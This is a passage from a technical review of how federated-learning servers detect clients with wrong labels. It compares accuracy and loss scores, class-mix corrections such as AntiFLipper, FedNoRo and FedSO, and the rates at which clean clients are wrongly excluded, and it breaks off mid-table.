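| C | 50% | 20% | 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.05 | 0.57 |
| D | 20% | 20% | 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.05 | 0.67 |

Client B has perfect labels but scores almost the same as client C, which has a fifth of its labels wrong. Client D has the same share of wrong labels as C but scores nine points higher than B. A server that removed the two lowest scorers would remove one clean client and keep a corrupted one.

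In this example, a clean client scores at least 0.50 whatever its class mix, and the lowest score belongs to a client with only cats. A client with an even mix scores below 0.50 once more than 31% of its labels are wrong, and a client with only ships does once more than 47% are. Heavy label noise therefore puts a client below every clean one whatever its mix, but moderate noise may not. The range of ambiguous noise levels depends on the gap between the model's accuracy on its best and worst classes.

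A server that knows a client's class shares and the model's accuracy on each class can also use the formulas to compute the client's expected score and subtract it from the reported one. The scores of A and B would then look normal for their mixes, while those of C and D would look too low. The next section covers the problems with this correction.

### Why more rounds do not help

Collecting marks over 80 rounds, as ClipFL does, helps with some errors and not with others, and a simple model shows which. Write client $j$'s score in round $t$ as

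$$s_{jt}=m_t+b_j+e_{jt}$$

where $m_t$ is the average score in that round, $b_j$ is a constant that depends on the client's data, and $e_{jt}$ is chance variation. After $T$ rounds, the variance of the average of the $e_{jt}$ is only $1/T$ of what it was in a single round, if they are independent. The constant $b_j$ is as large as ever. It includes the effect of wrong labels, but also that of the class mix.

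Suppose that chance variation has a standard deviation of ten percentage points. For three pairs of the clients above, the chance that the first client has the higher average score is:

| Pair | After 1 round | After 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A (clean, even mix) above C (wrong labels, even mix) | 82% | over 99.9% |
| A (clean, even mix) above B (clean, mostly cats) | 80% | over 99.9% |
| B (clean, mostly cats) above C (wrong labels, even mix) | 53% | 61% |

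Repetition was designed for cases like the first pair, where two clients have the same class mix but one has wrong labels. After 16 rounds, the server is almost certain to detect them. But repetition also makes the server just as certain that B is worse than A in the second pair, although both have perfect labels, and the server still can't tell B from C.

Part of $b_j$ comes from chance. If a client happens to hold pictures that are harder than usual for their class, it holds the same ones in every round, so more rounds do not average out that effect either.

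Karimireddy and colleagues make the same distinction for updates. In their method, each client sends a running average of its recent gradients, so that the variation between one batch of examples and the next largely cancels out. They note that the averaged gradients still differ between clients, and call this the key challenge. Their limit on the final error has the same structure:

$$O\!\left(c\,\delta\zeta^2+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{LF^0}{T}\left(c\,\delta+\frac1n\right)}+\frac{LF^0}{T}\right)$$

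Here σ measures the variation within a client, while ζ, δ and $T$ are again the differences between clients, the share of corrupted clients and the number of rounds. The other symbols are constants for the problem, the number of clients and the aggregation rule. As $T$ grows, the second and third terms shrink to zero and the first does not change. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) likewise finds that the lowest possible error does not depend on σ, and that suitable training methods can remove the effect of σ.

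### When exclusion lowers the score further

$b_j$ stays constant only while the server trains on the same clients. Suppose the server excludes B, the clean client with mostly cats, and the joint model's accuracy on cats falls from 50% to 30% because it now sees fewer of them. B's score falls from 0.58 to 0.42, which seems to confirm the decision. But the score of another clean client, with 65% cats, also falls, from 0.64 to 0.51. This is lower than the 0.58 for which the server excluded B, so if the server keeps the same threshold, it will exclude this client next and have even fewer cats to train on.

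There is evidence for each step of this loop. For the first, *Mitigating Data Absence in Federated Learning Using Privacy-Controllable Data Digests* (2022) describes a test on CIFAR-10 with four clients and α = 0.1, in which the largest client left after 50 rounds and came back after 100. Under three common training algorithms, the joint model's accuracy dropped at once, as it forgot within a few rounds what it had learned from that client. Accuracy generally did not fully recover after the client returned. This is an extreme case, because with only four clients, one departure removes a large part of the data.

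In the second step, lower scores cause further exclusions. Rahman and colleagues ran their scheme on strongly skewed data with no corrupted clients, using uncorrected reported accuracies. The scheme excluded more clients over successive rounds until most of the 20 were gone. They attribute this to raw accuracy penalizing hard classes. The loop between lower scores and exclusions is probably why the exclusions continued after the first few.

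*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) analyzes a similar feedback loop outside federated learning. In its example, a service has two groups of 1,000 users each, and users leave more often when the model makes more mistakes about them. The model begins equally accurate for both groups. By chance, one group loses slightly more users, so the next model gives it slightly less weight, and after 500 rounds that group has almost disappeared. In screening, the server removes clients rather than users choosing to leave, but a group's weight in training shrinks in the same way. The loop can therefore start from a random fluctuation, even when both groups are equally hard for the model at first.

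### Small datasets and hard pictures

Even a client with an ordinary class mix and perfect labels may score low. One reason is that scores based on fewer examples vary more by chance. If the joint model is right 70% of the time, a score based on $n$ examples has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/n}$. In Rahman and colleagues' split at α = 0.1, that is 3.8 percentage points for the smallest client, with 143 examples, and 0.4 for the largest, with 10,704. About one in 40 clients with 143 examples would score more than 7.5 points too low by chance. In the cats-and-ships example, 11 or 12% wrong labels would lower the score of a client with an even mix by about 7.5 points.

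Another reason is that some correctly labelled images are hard to classify. *FedRG* (2026) criticises the common practice of treating a small loss as a sign of a clean label. Hard examples with correct labels often keep a large loss, so methods that rely on this practice discard them. The model also eventually memorises wrong labels, and their loss falls until these methods treat them as clean. A hospital that takes referrals from other hospitals might hold many of the hardest scans in a federation and so appear, judged by loss, to have the worst labels.

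Peng and colleagues measured memorisation on CIFAR-100. A model trained on the wrong labels predicted 59% of them, while a model that had never seen those labels predicted 0.6%. A client's accuracy can therefore rise because the joint model has learned that client's mistakes.

They also work out how far a server or client should trust a label that the model finds unlikely. Take 100 classes and a client with 40% of its labels wrong, and suppose the model gives an example's label a probability of only 5%. The odds that the label is right are the model's odds multiplied by a factor for the client:

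$$\frac{w}{1-w}=\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\lambda$$

Here $w$ is the probability that the label is right, and λ is the ratio of how often the client keeps a correct label to how often it turns the likely alternatives into this one. If the client's errors spread over all 99 other classes, any particular mistake is rare, so λ is about 148 and $w$ is 89%. If the client always makes the same mistake for each class, and the model's alternatives are exactly the classes the client mislabels as this one, λ is 1.5 and $w$ is 7%. The same prediction for the same label should therefore lead to opposite conclusions at two clients with the same noise rate, which a loss averaged over all of a client's examples cannot take into account.

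### Labelling conventions

Hospitals often label the same thing in different ways, and each may be right by its own rules. *Collaborative training of medical artificial intelligence models with non-uniform labels*, which used more than 680,000 chest radiographs from five hospitals, calls incompatible labelling "the norm rather than the exception".

Mahanipour and Khamfroush (2026), in *One Round Is All You Need*, study hospitals that each label only the diseases they specialise in. A heart centre, for example, labels signs of heart disease but not pneumonia. Training code usually treats an unlabelled disease as absent, so the heart centre's data contain systematic false negatives, and its model learns never to predict pneumonia. Mahanipour and Khamfroush point out that methods for noisy labels do not fit this case, because those methods model the missing entries as symmetric noise.

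Whether the server notices a client's missing labels depends on how it computes accuracy. In ChestXray14, a public collection of chest X-rays, about 0.9% of the images show pneumonia. Suppose a heart centre has 10,000 similar images and doesn't label pneumonia in any of the 90 that show it. Over 99% of its pneumonia labels are correct, so its accuracy looks excellent, but the wrong labels are on all 90 images that could teach the model about pneumonia. If the server instead measures accuracy only on images that show pneumonia, the centre looks like the worst client in the federation, although its heart labels may be the best.

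*Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer* (Tölle, Garthe and colleagues, 2025) describes a real federation of eight German university hospitals with a total of 8,104 CT scans of the heart. All eight had marked the points that surgeons use to size an artificial valve. Only a few had marked calcium deposits or the membranous septum, a thin part of the wall between the heart's chambers, and most scans had no labels at all. Tölle and colleagues kept all eight hospitals and trained a separate model for each type of label, using only the hospitals that had it.

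Hospitals can also disagree about what a disease looks like. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) trained models on four large public collections totaling over 200,000 chest X-rays and tested each model on the other collections. The models performed well across collections for some findings, such as an enlarged heart, and badly for others. For "infiltration", the ranking was inverted between PadChest, a Spanish collection, and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Cohen and colleagues argue that the main cause is differences in the labels, not the images. If different scanners or patients were the whole problem, it would be surprising for the models to perform well on more than half of the findings and so variably on the rest.

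Their figures for human disagreement support this. When three raters relabelled part of the NIH collection, they failed to agree on 10% of pictures for airspace opacity and 6% for nodule or mass. Other groups' relabelling of NIH pictures often agreed poorly with the original labels, with an agreement score as low as 10% for pneumonia, where 100% is perfect. Cohen and colleagues suggest treating each prediction as specific to its source, such as "NIH Pneumonia".

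The accuracy formula above assumes that the joint model is equally accurate on every client's examples of a class, which may not hold when clients use different labeling conventions. If nine hospitals call a faint shadow pneumonia and the tenth does not, the joint model will follow the nine, and the tenth will score low even after a correction for its class mix. A federation that wants one definition may reasonably count the tenth hospital's labels as wrong, even though they are not careless mistakes.

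Segmentation labels, which outline structures in an image, can differ in more ways. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (2026) lists inconsistent outlines, missing or extra objects and confused classes, and attributes them to differences between annotators, targets that are hard to recognise, human error and the growing use of automatic labels.

Tölle and colleagues measured differences in labelling directly by having every annotator in the participating clinics label scans from the same public dataset. Because everyone saw the same scans, differences in class mix, difficulty and number of patients could not affect the comparison. They also compared the relative positions of the marked points across hospitals, which can reveal odd labels without exposing patients' data. However, the shared scans only test how the annotators work, so they would not reveal a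 fault in a hospital's existing files, such as a column of labels shifted by one row.

### Loss against uncertainty

An accuracy score only counts whether the model's first choice matches the label. A client could also record how improbable the model finds the label, which is the loss, or how unsure the model is about the picture whatever its label says, which is the uncertainty. One common measure of uncertainty is the entropy, which is zero if the model gives one class a probability of 1 and grows as the model spreads its probability over more classes. For three classes (cat, dog, ship), the two signals behave as follows:

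| Picture | Model's probabilities | Label | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture of a cat | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | cat | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Same picture | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | dog | 3.00 | 0.39 |
| Blurred picture of a cat | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | cat | 0.69 | 1.03 |

A wrong label raises the loss but does not change the entropy, which does not depend on the label. A damaged picture raises both. A sharp, correctly labeled picture of an unusual cat could give the same numbers as the last row, so neither the loss nor the entropy can distinguish a damaged picture from a hard one.

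Scott, Luo and Ho (2026), in *Different Corruptions, Different Signals*, tested how well the signals work in federated learning. They trained an image model, ResNet-20, with federated averaging for 50 rounds on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. All ten clients took part in every round, and the data were skewed with α = 0.1, 0.3 or 1.0. They corrupted 20%, 40% or 60% of the examples in two, four, six or eight of the clients. Each corrupted example got either a random wrong label, which stayed the same in every round, or random noise added to its picture. With a clean condition and three random seeds for each setting, this came to 450 runs. Each round, they tested the joint model on every client's data, as in the second score above, but did not act on the results, so no client lost influence.

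The study recorded the loss and four measures of uncertainty. One measure came from an extra part of the network that learned to estimate uncertainty. The other three came from running the model 20 times with different random parts switched off and measuring how unsure each run was or how much the runs disagreed. Of these, the average entropy of the 20 runs was best at detecting noise.

#### Ranking clients when nothing is corrupted

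For each set of clients they corrupted, Scott and colleagues took the same clients' scores from the matching clean run and calculated the AUC as if those clients were corrupted. A signal that responded only to corruption should give about 0.5. On CIFAR-10 the AUC fell as low as 0.36 and rose as high as 0.67, while on SVHN it stayed between 0.45 and 0.66. These differences come entirely from the clients' ordinary data. With two chosen clients and eight others, the AUC is based on only 16 pairs, and each chosen client is in half of them, so one client with hard classes can change the AUC a lot.

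In the runs with wrong labels, the four uncertainty measures ranked clients on CIFAR-10 with AUCs from 0.41 to 0.63. These all fall within the range from the clean runs, so even the 0.63 does not show that uncertainty detects bad labels. On SVHN, average entropy reached an AUC of 0.73, somewhat above that range.

#### Comparing examples within one client

Scott and colleagues therefore also compared corrupted and clean examples within the same client, using the same joint model. Differences between clients cannot affect this test, although the corrupted examples may by chance be harder than the clean ones. The first two rows below give the AUCs for this test, and the next two give the AUCs for ranking whole clients. All four are averaged over every setting.

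| | Wrong labels, CIFAR-10 | Wrong labels, SVHN | Image noise, CIFAR-10 | Image noise, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples within a client, by loss | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Examples within a client, by average entropy | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Clients, by the joint model's accuracy | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Clients, by average entropy | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Joint model's test accuracy with eight clients corrupted at 60% | 31.1% | 59.5% | 70.8% | 93.6% |

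Within a client, loss found the wrong labels, but all four uncertainty measures did no better than guessing, scoring 0.49 or 0.50. The joint model usually remained confident about what the picture showed, whatever the label. For image noise, average entropy was slightly better than loss, and it beat loss in every setting where at least four clients had noisy pictures.

The last row shows how much each kind of corruption changed the joint model's accuracy. With clean data, the model reached 69.7% on CIFAR-10 and 93.2% on SVHN. Wrong labels lowered accuracy by up to 39 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on SVHN, while image noise raised it by 0.2 to 1.4 points. A server that checked only uncertainty would have flagged the clients with harmless image noise and missed those with wrong labels.

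Image noise probably does more harm in some settings than it did in Scott and colleagues' experiments. They drew new noise in every round, which resembles the standard technique of varying training images to make a model more robust. A scratched lens would spoil the same part of every picture in every round, and the model might learn the scratch. Scott and colleagues also tested only one strength of noise.

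Loss became less reliable as wrong labels became more common. Its AUC within a client fell from 0.93 in the mildest setting to 0.70 in the worst on CIFAR-10, and from 0.98 to 0.86 on SVHN. Loss depends on the joint model being mostly right, but in the worst CIFAR-10 setting the model was wrong on more than two thirds of the test images. Scott and colleagues tested only random errors. They expect that errors that always give a class the same wrong label could change the results, because the model may then learn the wrong label as the true one.

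Scott and colleagues cite two methods that successfully use uncertainty to find clients with about 90% of their labels wrong. Those methods test each client's returned model on the server's data, and a client that has learned almost nothing useful may well return an unsure model. Scott and colleagues' own tests used the joint model and clients with at most 60% of their labels wrong.

#### How ambiguous accuracy is in practice

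The third row of the table is good news for accuracy. Ranking clients by the joint model's accuracy on their data put those with wrong labels below clean ones almost every time, and skew reduced this only a little:

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Wrong labels, SVHN | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Image noise, CIFAR-10 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

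How ambiguous an accuracy drop is depends on the type and amount of noise. An AUC of 0.91 means that about one pair in eleven is in the wrong order, and the errors occur where the cats-and-ships example suggests they would. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was between 0.90 and 0.94 when corrupted clients had 20% of their labels wrong, and 0.99 or higher when they had 60% wrong. Mild label noise affects accuracy about as much as a skewed class mix does, and heavy label noise affects it much more. Image noise barely changes accuracy, so the class mix matters relatively more and the ranking is much worse.

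These results are compatible with the runs in which Rahman and colleagues' scheme excluded most of the clean clients based on their raw accuracy, because an AUC measures only how the clients are ranked when some are corrupted. It doesn't give the server a cutoff for excluding clients, and even when every client is clean, one of them ranks last. Scott and colleagues never excluded anyone, so their clean clients with hard classes kept contributing, and the joint model kept learning those classes.

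## Can the server correct a score for the classes a client holds?

A server can correct a client's reported accuracy by subtracting the accuracy that its class mix predicts. AntiFLipper, the self-report scheme of Rahman and colleagues, does this in every round. The difference is the client's residual:

$$r_j=a_j-\sum_k\pi_{jk}\hat A_k$$

Here $\pi_{jk}$ is the share of client $j$'s examples with label $k$, and $\hat A_k$ is the server's estimate of the joint model's accuracy on class $k$.

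### AntiFLipper step by step

Each round has six steps:

1. Each client reports its class counts and how many examples of each class the joint model got right.
2. The server pools the reports into one accuracy per class, giving more weight to clients that it trusts more.
3. It computes each client's residual.
4. It adjusts each client's trust score according to the residual.
5. A client whose trust falls below a threshold gets a flag. After a set number of flags the server excludes it for good, but it never excludes more than 40% of all clients.
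6. The server averages the remaining models, weighted by trust.

The server also compares each client's changes to the network's final layer with the median change and flags clients whose changes are unusually different. This second check does not depend on what clients report.

An earlier version of the scheme compared each report with the plain average of all reports. Here is the residual for the four cats-and-ships clients, two of which have 20% of their labels swapped. The joint model is right on 50% of cats and 90% of ships. The last column assumes the clients are the same size and the server trusts them equally.

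| Client | Pictures labelled "cat" | Reported accuracy | Expected accuracy | Residual | Residual with pooled estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (clean) | 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | +0.06 |
| B (clean, mostly cats) | 80% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | +0.06 |
| C (corrupted) | 50% | 0.57 | 0.70 | −0.13 | −0.07 |
| D (corrupted, mostly ships) | 32% | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.11 | −0.05 |

Unlike the raw reports, the residuals separate the clean clients, which are both at zero, from the corrupted ones, which are both clearly below it. D's residual is slightly closer to zero than C's because D's swapped labels also distort its class counts, since only 20% of its pictures show cats but 32% are labeled as cats.

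A real server doesn't know the 50% and 90%, so it has to estimate them from the reports. Half of the reports in this example come from corrupted clients, which pulls the estimates down to 44% and 84%. Every expected accuracy then falls, so the clean clients seem to do better than expected and the corrupted ones seem to fall less far short. The clean clients still rank above the corrupted ones, and the gap between the groups is nearly as wide as before.

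### What the correction changed

Rahman and colleagues tested the scheme on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, repeating each setting three times. In the settings with corrupted clients, eight of the 20 flipped all their labels. When no client was corrupted, the server excluded an average of 16.0 clients at α = 0.5 and 18.3 at α = 0.1 if it used uncorrected reports. The table shows what each part of the scheme contributes.

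| Method | Accuracy, α = 1, eight corrupted | Accuracy, α = 0.1, none corrupted | Clean clients excluded, α = 0.1, none corrupted | Accuracy, α = 0.1, eight corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 44.2% | 57.6% | – | 43.8% |
| Uncorrected reports | 71.0% | 16.3% | 92% | 13.0% |
| Uncorrected reports, capped exclusions | 71.1% | 16.8% | 40% | 12.5% |
| Residual, capped exclusions | 70.7% | 60.2% | 2% | 49.1% |
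| Full AntiFLipper | 72.0% | 54.3% | 0% | 49.1% |

At α = 1, uncorrected reports did about as well as the residual, so testing only with mild skew would not have revealed the problem. At α = 0.1, they produced a model only a little better than guessing among ten classes. The cap reduced exclusions from 18.3 clients to 8.0 but hardly improved accuracy, presumably because the server still gave most of the weight to clients with easy classes. The residual brought exclusions close to zero.

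With α = 1 and eight corrupted clients, the full scheme excluded every corrupted client and no clean one. In the same setting, FLTrust, which compares updates with one trained on 100 clean examples, flagged 44% of the clean clients. With two corrupted clients, AntiFLipper reached 74.1% and plain averaging 74.3%, so screening did not help when the damage was small.

In a test closer to accidental errors, the eight corrupted clients had only 25% of their labels flipped, again at α = 1. AntiFLipper still excluded all eight and no clean clients, though this took until round 39. But its model reached 72.1%, compared with 73.6% for plain averaging of all clients. At 50% flipped labels, the figures were 71.3% and 71.9%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the loss to excluding the corrupted clients' correctly labelled data.

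Corrupted clients are harder to detect when the skew is strong. Over the first ten rounds, the residual's AUC was 0.56 to 0.65 at α = 0.1, compared with 0.73 to 0.91 at α = 1. The scheme still eventually found 23 of the 24 corrupted clients in the three runs at α = 0.1, without excluding a clean one. Where it found them all, it took until round 70 on average. Repetition could help because the residual had removed most of the effect of the class mix, so much of what stayed constant from round to round was the effect of wrong labels.

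When no clients were corrupted, the full scheme scored 3.3 points below plain averaging at α = 0.1, although it excluded no one. The residual without the final-layer check scored 2.6 points above it. The check may have flagged clean clients often enough to reduce their influence. The standard deviation between runs was 7 to 10 points, so these differences are weak evidence for or against the check.

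### When one client holds most of a class

The pooled estimate includes the report of the client that the server is judging. Suppose a corrupted client holds a share $w$ of all the examples labelled "frog", and the joint model is right on a proportion $A$ of the other clients' frogs but on only $C$ of this client's. With equal trust, the pooled accuracy is $wC+(1-w)A$, and the client's residual on this class is

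$$C-\bigl(wC+(1-w)A\bigr)=-(1-w)(A-C)$$

With $A=0.80$ and $C=0.05$, the residual is −0.68 if the client holds a tenth of the frogs, but −0.15 if it holds 80% of them. If it holds all of them, the residual is zero and the server can't use it to detect the client. With 20 clients and α = 0.1, a single client holds over half of a given class about 45% of the time, so large shares are common under strong skew.

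Rahman and colleagues suggest leaving the client's own report out of the reference, which would restore the full shortfall of −0.75 in the example. But a client that holds all the frogs would then have no reference. Its low accuracy could mean that frogs are hard to classify or that its labels are wrong, and the server cannot tell which from counts alone. The same weakness undermines the defence against false reports. At α = 0.1, AntiFLipper found only one of 24 corrupted clients that reported false accuracies.

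The residual doesn't correct for hard examples either, so a hospital with unusually difficult scans will score low even if its labels are perfect.

### What the class counts reveal

AntiFLipper requires each client to disclose how many examples of each class it has, which for a hospital means how many patients it has with each disease. This may expose little extra information when the server receives each update separately. *Whispers of Data* (Ma et al., 2025) describes attacks that estimate a client's label proportions from the changes in its model's parameters, and *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (2025) cites earlier demonstrations that a federated server can do this. However, an estimate reveals less than an exact count, and under secure aggregation the server would not see individual updates.

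Rahman and colleagues point out that the server needs only the totals for each class. Secure aggregation could add up the counts, the server could send back the accuracies, and each client could compute its own residual and return only that number. They have not built this version. It would keep each client's class counts private, but the server would have to trust clients to calculate the residual correctly as well as to be honest.

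### Asking clients that hold the same classes

Another option is for clients to test one another's models on the classes they share. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, designed such a scheme against deliberate poisoning:

1. Each client tells the server which classes it has enough examples of, for instance more than 100 pictures of cars. The answer for each class is only yes or no.
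2. The server shuffles the updates and averages them in small batches, which gives a few "sub-models".
3. It sends each sub-model to several clients that hold the relevant classes, but never to a client whose own update is in it.
4. Each of these evaluators reports, again as yes or no, whether the sub-model classifies each of its classes correctly.
5. The server lowers the weight of sub-models that evaluators report as bad.

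The yes-or-no reports stop a single evaluator from swaying the result with an extreme number. If $e$ evaluators test a sub-model and $r\ge1$ of them report a problem, its weight is

$$c=\max\left(0,\ v\left[1-\left(\frac{2(r-1)}{e-2}\right)^2\right]\right)$$

Zhao and colleagues set $v=0.5$, so one report halves the weight, and reports from half of the evaluators reduce it to zero. A single report does not remove the whole weight because one evaluator may be mistaken. With ten evaluators, three reports leave a weight of 0.375.

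Evaluators test a model only on classes they hold, so the scheme doesn't penalise it for failing on classes an evaluator lacks. The scheme needs several clients to hold each class, which Zhao and colleagues state as an assumption. Strong skew breaks this assumption for the same reason that it breaks the pooled estimate. If only four other clients hold a class and two of them mislabel it, there is a one in six chance that a pair of evaluators drawn at random from the four will be the two that mislabel it.

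A client whose labels are accidentally corrupted is also a bad evaluator. Zhao and colleagues calculate that with ten malicious clients among 100 and three evaluators per sub-model, malicious evaluators would let a bad model pass with probability 0.0003. When errors are accidental, the server is more likely to make the opposite mistake and reject a good sub-model. If 30% of clients have labels so bad that any good sub-model fails on them, at least two of the three evaluators will wrongly report a good sub-model 22% of the time, and the server will discard it.

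Batching also means that each report affects every client whose update is in the sub-model. In their set-up, 50 clients train in each round and five updates make up a sub-model, so one corrupted update can make four clean clients lose their influence for that round. Testing also requires sending 30 extra copies of the sub-models per round, or 110 MB for a 3.67 MB model. *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) later used participants' own data to validate models in a similar way.

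### One loss for each class

A server can also keep easy and hard classes separate by not averaging over them. *FedNoRo* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cancer hospital and a general hospital. Cancer cases are rare across the federation, so the joint model does worse on them, and the cancer hospital's average loss is high even if all its diagnoses are correct.

FedNoRo first trains a joint model for 10 or 20 rounds, and each client then computes its average loss separately for each class. If a client has no examples of a class, the server fills the gap with the lowest loss that any client has for that class, on the reasoning that a class with no examples has no wrong labels. It then rescales each class so that the lowest loss becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Here is how this works for four clients, with losses chosen for illustration:

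| Client | Share of cats | Loss on cats | Loss on ships | Average loss | Rescaled losses | Combined length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (clean) | 50% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0, 0.33 | 0.33 |
| F (clean) | 90% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.25, 0 | 0.25 |
| G (corrupted) | 50% | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1, 1 | 1.41 |
| H (clean) | 0% | none | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0, 0.33 | 0.33 |

F has a higher average loss than G because F holds mostly cats, but G is the worst client on each class. The server finds clients like G by fitting a two-component Gaussian mixture model, which describes the clients' lists of losses as two bell-shaped groups. The server then labels the group with the higher losses as corrupted.

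Wu and colleagues tested this on 67,969 brain scans showing five types of bleeding, divided among 20 clients. In corrupted clients, 30 to 50% of the labels were wrong. "Balanced training" in the table means adjusting each client's training so that its common classes do not dominate.

| Signal | Precision, six corrupted | Recall, six corrupted | Precision, eight corrupted | Recall, eight corrupted |
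|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average loss | 57% | 95% | 61% | 79% |
| One average loss, balanced training | 47% | 100% | 80% | 89% |
| Loss per class | 91% | 97% | 100% | 66% |
| Loss per class, balanced training | 98% | 99% | 100% | 81% |
| Same, with rescaling (full method) | 99% | 99.7% | 100% | 90% |

With six corrupted clients, using one average loss wrongly flagged about four of the 14 clean clients, while the full method flagged almost none. These averages come from repeating the grouping step 10,000 times. The repetitions show that the grouping is stable, but not that it would work if the data were divided differently.

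The clients' data also differed only mildly. The Dirichlet parameter was 2.0 for the brain scans, and each client had a 90% chance of holding any given class. At α = 0.1, a client may have only a handful of examples of a class, and one odd picture could give that client the highest loss for the class and a rescaled value of 1. When all clients are clean, rescaling still stretches even tiny differences to the full range from 0 to 1, so a mixture with two groups will tend to find two groups anyway. Wu and colleagues did not report the method's results with no corrupted clients.

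According to *FedRG*, FedNoRo relies on small losses, so it has to act before the model memorises wrong labels. *FedPCA* (2025) tries to improve on the loss by using a dispersion score alongside it, which tends to be high for clients with common data and low for clients with rare data. The server sorts clients into three groups. Those with low loss and high dispersion hold common data, those with high loss and low dispersion hold rare data, and those whose loss is unexpectedly high for their dispersion probably have wrong labels. Because rare data has its own group, the server doesn't have to classify every unusual client as either clean or corrupted.

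### Judging each label instead of each client

Peng and colleagues apply the correction to single labels. Their method, FedSO, gives every label a trust weight, which is the estimated probability that the label is right. For a picture that client $k$ has labelled $j$, Bayes' rule gives

$$w=\frac{L_j\,\pi_k(j)\,T_k(j\mid j)}{\sum_c L_c\,\pi_k(c)\,T_k(j\mid c)}$$

where $L_c$ measures how strongly the picture itself points to class $c$, $\pi_k(c)$ is the share of class $c$ in the client's data, and $T_k(j\mid c)$ is how often the client labels an example of class $c$ as $j$. Suppose a picture carries the label "cat" but looks more like a ship, with $L$ equal to 0.3 for cat and 0.7 for ship:

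| Client's data | Client's error rate | Calculation | Trust in the label "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% cats | 20% | 0.192 / (0.192 + 0.028) | 87% |
| 20% cats | 20% | 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.112) | 30% |
| 20% cats | 2% | 0.059 / (0.059 + 0.011) | 84% |

The same picture labeled "cat" should be trusted if its client has many cats or labels carefully, but not if the client has few cats and makes many labeling errors.

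The evidence $L$ must come from a model that has not memorised the label. Each client therefore splits its data in half, and the federation trains two "teacher" models, one on each half. Each teacher provides evidence only for the labels it did not train on. The client then estimates its own class shares and error pattern by alternately guessing the true classes from the current estimates and updating the estimates from those guesses. These estimates never leave the client. Finally, the federation trains a new model on all the original labels, each weighted by its trust, so it excludes no client or label from training.

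In the main tests, 20 clients held data split with α = 0.5, and about 40% of labels were wrong. The figures are accuracies, except those for the brain scans, which are recall averaged over the five types of bleeding.

| Data | Plain averaging | FedNoRo | Best other method | FedSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, simulated errors | 72.8% | 66.9% | 83.7% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100, simulated errors | 40.7% | 42.5% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
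| CIFAR-10, human errors | 69.1% | 65.5% | 79.5% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-100, human errors | 50.9% | 51.5% | 58.6% | 61.4% |
| Brain scans, simulated errors | 26.7% | 29.4% | 43.1% | 49.3% |

FedNoRo did worse than plain averaging on CIFAR-10 because it looks for a group of clean clients, and in the simulated tests every client had the same noise rate. Only part of FedSO's lead over plain averaging comes from its trust weights. It also uses an encoder pretrained on the clients' images without using their labels, and a loss function that tolerates wrong labels. With those two features but no trust weights, accuracy was 82.1% on CIFAR-10 and 62.4% on CIFAR-100, so the weights added about 5.7 and 5.6 points.

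Peng and colleagues also measured how much each half of the correction contributes. When all clients shared one set of class proportions, accuracy fell by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100. When they shared one error pattern, it fell by 0.4 and 0.2. On CIFAR-10, the AUC for telling wrong labels from right ones was 0.977 for FedSO, 0.971 with a shared error pattern and 0.922 with shared class proportions. In these tests, knowing which classes a client holds mattered more than knowing how it mislabels them.

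Correcting for the class mix loses some correctly labeled rare data. The formula treats a label as suspicious if the client seldom uses it, and this is often justified. Among labels that a client used less than half as often as the federation did, 53% were wrong on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, using the client's own class shares cut the proportion of these wrong labels that FedSO accepted from 13.4% to 2.1%, but raised the proportion of correct rare labels that it rejected from 14.3% to 32.5%. A clean client's few examples of an uncommon class are therefore among the most likely to lose their influence, even though the client keeps training.

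FedSO is also weaker when many clients make the same mistake. Even without training on them, the teachers predicted 12 to 13% of the wrong labels from human annotators, compared with 5% or less of simulated wrong labels. The AUC fell to 0.889 on CIFAR-100 with human errors. Peng and colleagues concede that a judgement based on the picture cannot tell a labelling convention from an error, so a hospital with its own definition of pneumonia would be trusted less under this scheme too. The method assumes that a class looks the same at every client, and the tests used only α = 0.5. Training the teachers takes 120 rounds of communication, or 40 in an equally accurate shorter version, on top of the 60 to 100 rounds for the encoder.

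## How often are clean clients removed, and what does removal cost?

Correcting a client's score for its class mix reduces wrong exclusions, but most published detectors don't do this. Many studies report only how many corrupted clients the server caught and how accurate the joint model became. Others also report the false-positive rate, which is the share of clean clients wrongly flagged as corrupted.

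### Measured false-positive rates

*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with seven published defences on four image datasets. Each federation trained for 100 rounds and had 20 clients with skewed data (α = 0.5), four of them malicious. The malicious clients added a small mark and a false label to 30% of their pictures, so that the joint model would learn to give any marked picture that label. The attack was deliberate, but the other 16 clients were clean and had skewed data, so the rate at which each defence flagged them also matters for accidental corruption.

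| Method | Tested by | Data | α | Corrupted clients | Clean clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
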